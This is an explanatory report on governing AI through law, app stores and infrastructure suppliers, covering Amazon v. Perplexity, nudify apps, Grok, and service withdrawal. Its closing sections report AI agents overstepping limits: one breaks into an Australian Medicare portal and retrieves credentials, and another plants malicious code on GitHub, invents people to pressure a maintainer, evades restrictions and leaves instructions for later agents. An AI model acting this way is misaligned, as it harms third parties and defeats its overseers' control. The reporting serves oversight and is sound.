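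**Computer misuse.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it an offence to access a computer intentionally without authorization. A victim can sue if its losses reach $5,000 in a year. Pattison and colleagues explain how courts have narrowed the law, most importantly in a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn's public profiles. Visiting pages that anyone can see without logging in does not count as access "without authorization". The CFAA is therefore little help to a newspaper whose articles are open to everyone, even if it has blocked a crawler by name, but it is more useful to a site that requires a login to view its pages.

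**Contract.** A site can forbid crawlers and agents in its terms of service and sue those who break them. In the LinkedIn case, the court upheld the site's right to ban automated access through its terms. But it can be hard to show that the other side agreed to them. When Meta sued the scraping company Bright Data, a court in 2024 allowed Bright Data to scrape public pages while logged out. A crawler's operator may not have accepted any terms if it never opened an account.

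A site that sues a crawler's operator for trespass would need evidence of harm, such as crawlers slowing its servers. In 2000 eBay used a trespass claim to get a court order that the auction-listing site Bidder's Edge stop crawling it. The crawler made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In 2003 California's highest court rejected Intel's trespass claim over mass emails because the emails had not damaged or impaired its computers.

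**Anti-circumvention.** As the rulings on Ziff Davis and Reddit showed, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act may protect an active block but not robots.txt. A publisher could argue that a crawler circumvents a firewall if it changes its name after the firewall has refused it. This seems the most promising ground for open websites, although courts have disagreed about similar claims.

### The EU opt-out

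EU law gives a written refusal more weight. A 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, on works that the user can lawfully access. Rightsholders can opt out, except where research organisations and cultural institutions are mining for scientific research. Under the directive, opt-outs for online material should be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs.

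A line in robots.txt is therefore closer to a request in the US, while in the EU it can help decide whether copying is legal. If a newspaper blocks training crawlers at its CDN but allows them in robots.txt, an AI company that gets the articles elsewhere could argue that the newspaper never opted out. Cloudflare's Bot Preference Sync lowers that risk by also writing the refusal into robots.txt.

Jurcys and Fenwick report criticism that the opt-out does little for individual creators, and artists who have never heard of robots.txt can hardly use it.

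### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's suit against Perplexity concerns an agent that logs in as a customer. A user asks the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser to find something on Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. All traffic to Amazon comes from the browser on the user's own computer.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this. It particularly objected that Comet did not announce when an agent was in control, since an announcement would have let Amazon block it. Amazon once blocked Comet anyway, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then deliberately changed the name Comet uses to identify itself.

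In March 2026 a federal judge in California sided with Amazon, barring Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordering it to destroy the data the agents had collected there (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The judge relied on Power Ventures, an earlier case in which a company kept sending messages through Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold within days (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

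On 4 August the appeals court threw the order out. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The reasoning of Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, runs as follows:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, which means a person or a company. The assistant is neither, however advanced it may be.
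2. The court therefore has to ask whether Perplexity used the assistant to enter Amazon's computers.
3. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send instructions, but they never connect to Amazon. It is the user who accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool.
4. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguity in favour of the accused. Amazon's reading could also make criminals of ordinary users who helped Perplexity get in.

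Amazon's claim under California's computer-access law failed for the same reason. The court also found little evidence that Comet had harmed Amazon. Amazon had argued, for example, that the assistant might not choose the best price for a customer.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider its August ruling. It argued that website owners should set the terms on which AI agents enter their systems, because those owners are best placed to guard against the dangers (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

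### What Amazon can still do

Smith limits the ruling to the evidence before the court and to the meaning of "access" in the two laws. The ruling leaves open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, or under the CFAA if new evidence showed that the company had more control over the assistant.

It probably wouldn't protect a company whose own servers visit the website, as Perplexity's do when crawling. Many remote-browser agents also run on a company's servers, so a court could treat them differently from Comet even when they do the same task for the same user. This distinction is odd from the shop's point of view, but it follows from the wording of an anti-hacking law.

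The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to admit anyone, and a footnote confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the assistant can't see people's passwords.

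People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon can use contract law more easily than a newspaper can, because its customers have accounts and have accepted its terms. But those terms bind the customer first. In comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how the ruling affects Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could bring claims against them.

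Goldman worries that if courts enforce every such term, people could get into serious legal trouble for visiting a site without first checking its conditions, but that if courts don't, a site that has clearly refused agents will have only its technical defences. Pattison and colleagues think someone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent, provided the agent identifies itself. Under that rule, Amazon would need a concrete reason to block Comet, and Perplexity would have to stop presenting it as an ordinary browser.

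## Screening AI apps in an app store

An app store can refuse an AI app before anyone uses it. The store has more time and information than a CDN because the developer has signed a contract under a name and must explain the app to a reviewer before release.

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require developers to supply a working login or demo mode, keep their servers running during the review, and describe every new feature in notes for the reviewer. Apple also scans each app for malware.

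Removing an app from a store is also a broader penalty than a site owner's block, which only keeps a crawler off that owner's site. After the removal, nobody can download the app from that store for any purpose. People who already have it can usually keep using it but won't get updates. Apple can also expel the developer.

Apple has less control in the EU and Japan, where developers can distribute iPhone apps through other marketplaces. Apple checks those apps against a shorter set of rules, which in April 2026 included its limits on code and data sharing but not its rules on sexual material or user-generated content.

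Reviewers don't have long for each app. In June 2026 Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, put submissions at well over 1,000 an hour, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines*. If each took a reviewer ten minutes, Apple would need about 170 reviewers working around the clock. Index.vn reports that submissions rose 84% in one quarter, partly because AI tools had made apps easier to write.

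### Consent before data goes to another company's AI

Apple's guidelines require developers to disclose any sharing of personal data with other companies, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first. A diary app that uses OpenAI's model to summarise entries would have to ask users before sending any entries to OpenAI.

Apple added this wording in November 2025, and Google introduced a matching rule for Android in July 2026, according to QAwerk's *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines*. QAwerk sells app testing, so it has an interest in making developers worry about compliance.

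A reviewer can check this rule fairly easily by using the feature and seeing whether the app asks. Developers still complain about how Apple applies it. *My App Review Rejection*, a post on Apple's developer forum, quotes a rejection in which Apple asks what data the app sends, who receives it, and whether the user has given permission. The developer had already tried to fix these points and couldn't tell what was still wrong. Another forum post, *iOS App Review*, describes repeated rejections in the same words despite several changes. Two complaints don't show how common the problem is, but a reviewer could have saved both developers some time by pointing to the missing text.

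The rule covers what users agree to, and a reviewer has no way to check what the AI company does with the data afterwards.

### Limits on generated content

Google Play's *AI-Generated Content* policy covers chatbots and apps that generate images or video from a user's prompt. Developers must prevent their apps from producing content that Google restricts, such as material that facilitates child abuse, and must let users report offensive output inside the app.

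Apple mostly applies its general rules to AI apps. It bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and requires apps with user-generated content to filter it and respond to reports. Developers are responsible for ensuring that any chatbot they offer in an app follows the guidelines.

In June 2026 Apple set out how it handles banned content in apps with user-generated content, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). Apple first asks the developer to remove the content and submit an improvement plan. If the response is inadequate, Apple may remove the app until the developer can show progress. Serious or repeated breaches can lead to immediate removal and expulsion.

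On 16 October Apple tightened its rules again, this time against sexual images of real people made without their consent. AiSeek's *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines* (2026), an automated news summary, describes a requirement that developers prevent, look for and remove such images, and a new guideline against adding undisclosed features after approval. The second change may be minor, since Rijo's *Apple's rule 2.3.14 bans discount prices in App Store creative assets* (2026) treats it as existing policy moved to a new place, and Apple's guidelines already banned "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" in April.

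App stores also relay governments' rules to developers. In November 2026 Apple added a page where developers can file compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

### Limits on new code, and a gap for agents

Reviewing an app accomplishes little if the app can change substantially after approval, so Apple forbids apps to "download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features", with some exceptions. An app that teaches programming may run downloaded code if the user can see and edit all of it. An app may also offer "mini apps" written in web languages if its developer lists them in an index and takes responsibility for them.

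Apple has been slower to make rules for AI agents. In May 2026 it was designing a system to allow agents while keeping its security and privacy standards, according to MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* (2026). Apple's June and October changes contained no rule on agents that act inside other apps.

For now, older rules limit some of what AI agents can do. An iPhone app can't read or write data outside its own area of the phone, which makes it hard for an agent to operate another app, such as a banking app. But the restriction doesn't affect an agent that runs on a company's servers and visits the bank's website from there. The app the user installs could do little more than take instructions, while the agent carries them out on servers that the app store's reviewers don't inspect.

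### Apps that undress people in photographs

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research arm of the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, tested how well the stores enforced their rules on sexual images. Google Play explicitly bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing". The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* describes the test:

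1. The researchers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". They tested dozens of the top results, and more apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared.
2. They uploaded AI-made pictures of women who do not exist.
3. They asked each app to show the woman naked or partly naked, or to put her face on a nude body.
4. They used only free features. If an app had none, they looked at the templates on its home screen.

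The researchers found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, or 64 different apps, since 38 were in both. After receiving the list, Google removed 31 apps. Apple said it removed 28, though the researchers counted 27. Each store removed a little over half of the apps on its list. Apple also warned other developers that it might remove their apps.

The count includes apps that showed women in bikinis and a few that the researchers judged by their templates alone. The 64 apps together had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, but many had other uses, so these totals are a poor measure of demand for undressing people. However, the researchers tested only dozens of apps, so they probably missed some.

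Most of the apps the researchers describe did not advertise what they could do. DreamFace offered talking avatars and dance videos, and its terms banned sexually explicit content, but it produced a topless video when the researchers asked for one. Apple's store rated it suitable for children aged nine and over. AI Dress Up, which promised "dressing room fun", blurred a nude image and then invited the user to tap to see it. When the researchers contacted its developer, Bizo Mobile, the company admitted the fault and released a corrected Android version the same day.

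Three lists from 2026 show what the stores did when somebody else found the apps:

| Date | Who made the list | Apps on the list | Removals soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project | 47 Apple, 55 Google | 27 or 28 Apple, 31 Google |
| April | The same group | At least 31 across both stores | 15 Apple, 7 Google |
| July | San Francisco's city attorney | 8 Apple, 5 Google | 3 Apple (no figure for Google) |

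The April figures come from IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*, and the 31 apps are only those whose age ratings allowed minors. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) gives the numbers in the city attorney's letters. InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026) gives Apple's reply, in which Apple also said it was closing the developer accounts behind the three apps.

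Each list came from a different kind of search, so the table can't show whether the problem grew or shrank, but it does show that the stores were still depending on outsiders six months after the first report. Apple's search box added to the problem by suggesting "image to video ai nsfw" when the researchers typed "AI NS" in April. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reports that both stores also ran advertisements for similar apps. Stores that can sell advertisements on searches for "nudify" are also able to have someone test the apps that appear.

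Sherman (2026), who campaigns for the women's group UltraViolet, cited larger figures in the autumn. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* cites a WIRED investigation that found a network of more than 400 apps capable of making sexual deepfakes, and a Tech Transparency Project estimate of $3.9 billion in revenue for Apple and Google. That estimate includes Grok, a general chatbot, so much of the money probably came from people who never made sexual deepfakes.

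### Grok and X

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which has its own app and is built into Musk's social network, X. In January 2026, people were using Grok on X to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján wrote to Apple and Google, urging them to remove the X and Grok apps until Musk dealt with the problem. The senators pointed out that the two companies had removed other apps much faster.

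X first limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. It later promised to stop Grok from editing pictures of people to show them in bikinis and other revealing clothes. Neither store removed either app, and 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* describes Apple as largely silent at the time.

In April NBC News obtained a letter in which Apple told the senators what it had done. By Apple's account, the case went as follows:

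1. Apple found that both X and Grok broke its guidelines.
2. It reviewed the developers' next submissions and decided that X had "substantially resolved" its violations, while Grok had not.
3. It rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app, as MacTech (2026) quotes from the letter.
4. After more changes, it accepted a later version of Grok (The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*).

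The threat may well have worked. Apple was able to demand changes from xAI without cutting off people who used X for news or Grok for homework. But this account comes only from Apple, which did not publish the tests that led it to approve the second version. Sherman still counted Grok among the undressing apps in December 2026.

Rejecting an update is also a weak remedy for this kind of harm. The existing version stayed in the store while Apple waited for a better one. Grok's image generator runs on xAI's servers, so its output depended much more on changes there than on the update Apple was reviewing. Apple could have taken a firmer intermediate step by requiring xAI to switch off editing of people's photographs until the new version passed review.

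The secrecy also kept the public from knowing, for about three months, whether Apple had excused Grok or was pressing it to change, and kept other developers from learning what standard Apple was applying. Apple improved on this in June by adding steps to its guidelines similar to those it had followed privately with Grok.

### AI tools that build apps

The third dispute was about apps for "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and an AI model writes it. Replit, Vibecode and Anything offered such apps for the iPhone, and all three ran into Apple's rule against code that changes what an app does.

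News broke in March 2026 that Apple had been blocking updates to Replit and Vibecode. Replit showed users their new programs in a web page inside its own app. According to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026), Apple was close to approving an update if Replit opened those programs in a separate browser, while Vibecode would probably have to stop generating software for Apple devices. The Decoder reports that Replit had not updated its app since January and had fallen from first to third in the download chart for developer tools, a drop Replit partly blamed on the block.

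The app Anything, which launched on the iPhone in November 2025, fared worse. Its co-founder, Dhruv Amin, says it has helped users publish thousands of apps in Apple's store. Apple began blocking its updates in December. Amin then submitted a version that moved previews to a browser, much as Apple was asking Replit to do, but Apple rejected it and removed the app on 26 March. Anything was back in the store by 3 April, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). Index.vn, drawing on TechCrunch, reports that Apple removed the app twice in all.

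Apple responded that it objected to breaches of its rules, not to vibe coding as such, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple steps up crackdown on vibe coding apps*. There is some support for this, since Apple was applying this kind of rule before AI could write a working app. *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*, a post on the blog mjtsai, links to earlier disputes over apps that ran code, including the programming tool Pythonista.

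The rule also has a sensible purpose, because someone could ask an app builder for a program that collects strangers' photographs, and no reviewer would have seen it. But Apple's compromise for Replit moves the same unreviewed program into a browser, where the user can still run it. This might stop the program from using permissions the user gave Replit, such as camera access, but otherwise the gain in safety seems small. Apple already lets other apps offer mini apps written in web languages. It also sells users of its own programming tools a route into the store, so critics had reason to suspect a commercial motive.

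### The complaint about uneven rules

Grok got a private warning and another chance, while Apple removed the app Anything after its developer had submitted a fix. Grok had produced sexual images of real people, including children, whereas Apple's complaint about Anything was that it ran unreviewed code. If penalties depended on harm, Grok should have been treated more strictly, so developers can reasonably question the difference.

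heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* describes a wider suspicion that the stores are gentler with rich companies whose apps have many users, and mentions earlier complaints about Meta's apps. Two cases can't prove this. Apple had been blocking Anything's updates for more than three months before it removed the app, and removing X would have affected far more people. But an app's popularity also increases the number of people it can harm, so it is a poor reason for leniency on its own.

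Apple's wording makes unequal treatment hard to detect. In its guidelines, Apple bans content that is "just plain creepy" and explains what behaviour is "over the line" by quoting a judge's remark that he knows it when he sees it. These vague terms let Apple act against a new kind of abuse without first writing a rule, but they also mean developers can't predict decisions or show that Apple decided a similar case differently. Developers can appeal, and EU law gives some of them further rights.

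Apple could make the comparison easier by publishing short, anonymous summaries of its decisions on AI apps. Each summary would include the rule applied, the evidence, the time allowed for a fix and the outcome.

### What a reviewer can and cannot see

The stores' main defence is that review protects users from many harms they never hear about. According to Apple figures quoted by Rijo, the company stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers in the previous year and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. Most of those customers could not have checked the apps themselves. However, these figures count only what Apple caught and don't measure how many bad apps it missed.

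How much review catches depends on where the problem is:

| Problem | Can a reviewer find it? |
|---|---|
| The app sends personal data to an AI company without asking | Usually, by using the feature |
| The app offers a template called "tear clothes" | Yes, by opening the app |
| The model undresses someone when a user types a request | Only by trying such requests |
| The developer changes the model on its server after approval | Only by testing the app again |
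| The developer offers the same service on a website | It is outside the store's control |

Typed requests are difficult to screen because a model may reject one and accept the next. WonderSnap, another app in the January test, had the "tear clothes" template. Its iPhone version rejected a request to show a woman topless but then accepted one to show her dancing in a bikini, while the Android version produced the topless video.

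If a model complies with one in 20 abusive requests, and each attempt is independent, a reviewer who tries five such requests has a 77% chance of seeing no problem. With 50 requests, the chance falls to about 8%. Software could send 50 requests to every image app at little cost, so human reviewers' limited time would matter less.

Many of the apps in the January test produced nudity in response to a plain request, without needing 50 attempts. Either Apple's and Google's reviewers had not tried such a request, or the apps had changed since approval. Outsiders can't tell which, but retesting popular image apps every month would address both. The stores could publish how many failed, which would be much better evidence than the number of apps they reject.

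Even if a store's testing were perfect, an undressing service it rejected could still operate on the web. Apple's guidelines tell developers whose apps don't suit its store that "there is always the open Internet". The service would lose the store's search results, advertisements and payment system, and probably many casual users, including children who might otherwise have come across it. But anyone who knew its address could still upload a photograph.

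## Withdrawing service from harmful AI services and agents

An AI undressing service that an app store rejects can carry on as a website, but it still needs servers and a way for visitors to reach it. The companies that supply these can end their contracts with the service. They can also cut off a customer whose AI agent attacks other people's systems, if they notice in time.

### What each supplier can switch off

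Suppose an undressing service keeps its website with a hosting provider and delivers it through a CDN. When a user uploads a photograph, the website sends it to an image model running on chips that the service rents from a cloud provider. Users log in through Google and pay by card.

| Supplier that withdraws | What stops | What the service needs to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting provider | The whole website | A copy of the site and another host |
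| CDN | Fast delivery and protection from attacks | Another CDN, or a host that can withstand attacks |
| Cloud provider | The image model, so the site can't make pictures | A copy of the model and other chips |
| Google | Login through Google accounts | Its own login system |
| Card processor | Card payments | Another processor, or cryptocurrency |

A prepared operator can switch providers quickly. Changing CDN mostly means editing the site's DNS records, which usually takes effect within a day or two. Moving to a new host might take a few hours if the operator has a recent backup, but the site may never return if the old host had the only copy. An image model that anyone can download will run on almost any company's chips.

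The operator can also look for a lenient supplier, so withdrawal often fails Kraakman's condition that the wrongdoer must not be able to get the service elsewhere. Withdrawal works better when several suppliers act together, or when the operator can't easily replace the supplier that withdraws.

### Daily Stormer, 8chan and Kiwi Farms

Cloudflare developed its approach to harmful customers through cases unrelated to AI. In August 2017 it dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, chief executive Matthew Prince wrote that the company's terms let it end service at its "sole discretion". The tipping point was a claim by the site's team that Cloudflare secretly shared their ideology. Other customers could learn little from this decision about what might get them removed.

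Two years later Cloudflare dropped 8chan, a message board where the man accused of a mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, had apparently posted beforehand. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, the company came closer to setting a test this time, saying it would reluctantly tolerate reprehensible content, but not platforms that had directly inspired tragic events and were "lawless by design". It also admitted that the Daily Stormer had soon come back online through one of Cloudflare's competitors.

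In September 2022 Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organised harassment, much of it against transgender people. Prince explained in *Blocking Kiwifarms* that specific threats had escalated into an emergency over 48 hours. He still called the decision "dangerous" for an infrastructure company, and thought the forum might return through other providers, which it later did.

### Why hosting and protection have different rules

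In a statement of its abuse policies, Cloudflare sorts its products into three groups and handles complaints about each differently. Hosting products store a customer's content on Cloudflare's machines. Security services include protection against floods of traffic that attackers send to knock a site offline. The third group is basic internet services, such as answering requests for a site's address.

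If Cloudflare stops hosting a page, the page disappears from its machines. If it stops protecting a site that another company hosts, the content stays where it was but the site is open to attack, which leaves attackers to decide whether it stays up. Refusing to answer requests for a domain's address is also a blunt measure, because it affects every page under the domain, including lawful ones.

Cloudflare has also argued that many of its customers run platforms of their own, and that stricter rules on its network would override theirs. It prefers to direct a complaint to whoever can deal with it most narrowly, which for a site behind its CDN usually means the host. According to Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse*, most reports it receives concern sites that use its pass-through services (its CDN and security products), and far fewer concern content it hosts.

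The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, rejects this defence. It argues that Cloudflare's services together keep extremist sites fast, reachable and safe from attack, no matter who hosts them. It contrasts Cloudflare with Amazon's cloud business, which has explicit prohibitions.

An article in Tech Policy Press disputes Cloudflare's fear of a slippery slope. After dropping the first two sites, Cloudflare reported a sharp rise in requests from authoritarian governments to cut off others. The article responds that refusing service to a few bad actors has not so far led to refusing everyone else. It also objects to leaving these decisions to the courts, since police and courts have often discounted harms reported by the people such forums target. Both sides may be right, because governments can request terminations without getting them. The requests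 are still a burden, particularly for a company with less money to resist them.

Cloudflare's distinction suits forums better than undressing services. A CDN that judges a forum has to weigh thousands of posts, many of them lawful. A website that sells nude pictures of people without their consent has very little lawful business to protect, and "lawless by design" describes it rather well. Cloudflare could drop such customers from its CDN without judging anyone's opinions.

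### Who supplies the undressing websites

In 2025 Lakatos and a colleague at Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reviewed 85 undressing websites and their code. Based on the code, Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites (73%). Google's login worked on 53. Some sites also took payments through PayPal, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase or other payment firms, either directly or through an intermediary.

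The count combines hosting with delivery, so it doesn't show how many sites Cloudflare would have judged under its stricter hosting rules. But it suggests that Amazon's written prohibitions had not kept such customers out.

Indicator found that ten of the leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months before. It also found that five of its top sites still used Cloudflare. The combined traffic total does not show whether visitors left closed sites for new ones. Steady traffic also does not prove that withdrawing service is useless, because large suppliers had mostly not withdrawn theirs.

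Later research helps explain how the operators survive. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph*, which covers August 2025 to March 2026, describes undressing services as "tenacious and adaptive" despite regulation and moderation. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that the sites depend on highly concentrated infrastructure and are often run by a fairly small number of connected groups. These groups share hosting and branding between sites and spread their operations across jurisdictions, which helps them evade enforcement.

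Suppliers can take advantage of this concentration. A host that removes one undressing website could search its records for other sites with the same payment details, account holder or code, and remove them the same day. If it waits for a complaint about each site, the operator can send users to another one.

Payments to undressing services are hard to cut off. ISD found that most of the Telegram bots that make sexual images of people without their consent, and some websites that do the same, accept Telegram Stars, a currency users can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. A card processor that refuses to serve an undressing service may therefore still process its customers' payments as ordinary app store purchases.

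### The closure of Mr. Deepfakes

Mr. Deepfakes was one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, and its forums let people buy and sell custom videos. It closed in May 2025, seven years after it began. CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down after service provider pulls support* notes that its targets included private individuals as well as celebrities.

Mr. Deepfakes' closing notice said that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that lost data had made it impossible to continue. In *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, 404 Media could not establish which provider it was or why it had acted, so it is unclear whether the provider was enforcing a rule, obeying a court order or cutting off a customer who hadn't paid.

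Mr. Deepfakes' loss of its data may have mattered as much as the loss of its supplier. It apparently had no content left to move to another company, while the Daily Stormer kept its content and needed only a new company to deliver it. A host can therefore do far more damage to a harmful site than a CDN can, at least when the operator has no backup.

Nobody seems to have measured where Mr. Deepfakes users went after the site closed, but they had cheap alternatives. An article published by USENIX, a computing association, gives an average price of $87.50 for a commissioned video on Mr. Deepfakes and $0.64 for an automatically edited photograph on undressing websites. A custom video takes more work, but most buyers no longer needed a skilled seller by the time the closure removed that market.

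### Civitai and the card processors

Civitai is a site where people share AI models and generate images. Some of its models could reproduce the likeness of specific real people, and users made sexual images of those people with them without consent. Card processors' effect on Civitai is easier to trace than the effect of most hosting decisions, although card processors are not infrastructure companies in the sense used here.

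In spring 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content under pressure from payment processors, 404 Media reported. It also stopped people from earning money on content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find. The site still lost its card processor in May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. From 23 May users could no longer buy Buzz, the site's currency for generating images, or start new memberships.

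Civitai then banned models of real people altogether. It attributed the ban partly to new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so the payment processors were not the only cause. But the sequence suggests that losing card payments had more effect on Civitai than the earlier warnings did.

After Civitai announced the ban, users downloaded the models and put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* calls this a concerted effort to archive them. Other users moved to a rival, Tensor.Art, which soon restricted images of real celebrities, also because of payment processors.

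The ban probably still reduced the harm. On Civitai a user could pick a model and generate pictures on the same site, whereas someone who downloads a model usually has to run it on their own computer or find another service. The extra work would put off casual users more than determined ones.

The cases of Civitai and Mr. Deepfakes suggest that warning time matters. Civitai's users saved the models after it announced its ban, whereas Mr. Deepfakes lost its data and shut down. Withdrawing service without warning is more likely to end the harm permanently, but it gives a misjudged customer no chance to object or to save innocent people's files. A host could partly avoid this tradeoff by blocking public access immediately and keeping a sealed copy of the data while it hears the customer's side.

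### An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

An AI agent presents a different problem, because the customer may be a respectable company that doesn't know what its agent is doing. Several companies might each see part of an attack. The developer has the agent's records, the cloud provider can see traffic leaving its machines, and the target's host or CDN can see requests arriving.

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was supposed to use published statistics. According to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, it had trouble finding them and gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal of the government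 agency Services Australia. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released in parliament:

1. On 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then broke into the Medicare portal.
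2. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after searching billions of past runs.
3. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
4. The agency's security staff saw the email the next afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
5. On 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a weakness.

The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.

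OpenAI therefore noticed first, but nearly eight weeks late, and published accounts don't mention anyone stopping the agent while it was inside the portal. The access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare came closest to successful enforcement. They blocked the agent, but it then tried elsewhere, much as the operator of a banned website looks for another provider.

OpenAI began its review after one of its agents broke into the systems of another victim, Hugging Face, and might not have done so otherwise. Hugging Face had spotted suspicious activity itself and reported it to law enforcement, according to The National (2026).

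OpenAI's first report was also incomplete. In an email to Services Australia, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that open a system. OpenAI's public account of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which Gibson quotes at length, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. It also apologised for both the breach and the company's response. OpenAI was still investigating when it sent the email, so there is no need to suspect deliberate concealment. But Services Australia initially had to rely on the company whose agent had broken in. Traffic records from an independent host or cloud provider would have given it something to check the email against.

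### A test that reached a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar failure a month later and caught it sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents attempted a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' maximum capabilities.

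In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project hosted on GitHub. It invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

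A volunteer or employee reading the code stopped the attack, and the organisation running the agent then stopped the agent. AISI acknowledges that the alert came from general monitoring rather than a system built to watch the test, and that in several cases the outcome depended on little more than human vigilance. AISI has found no real-world harm.

GitHub was the infrastructure company closest to the attack. AISI told GitHub about the malicious activity before publishing its report, and GitHub confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms. AISI and GitHub then removed what the agent had left behind and notified users it had contacted. GitHub's defences helped indirectly, because the agent used the anonymity network to get round some of GitHub's restrictions and this traffic set off AISI's alarm.

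Faster removal might also have limited the damage. One agent left messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A host that promptly deletes a malicious agent's accounts can therefore hinder the next agent, even if it acts too late to stop the first.

Infrastructure companies may still be able to catch agents, despite these two incidents. AISI found its own by watching outgoing traffic, and a cloud provider could offer the same monitoring to customers who run risky tests. The provider would need to know which customers those were, because many people use anonymity networks for good reasons, and an unknown customer's use of one would be weak evidence of an attack.

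### Asking cloud providers to check their customers

Two years earlier, in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues had proposed a larger role for cloud providers, as intermediaries that governments could use to regulate the most advanced AI. The providers would protect models from theft, keep records that governments could use, verify what their AI customers were doing, and enforce rules. Banks already do something similar when they check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

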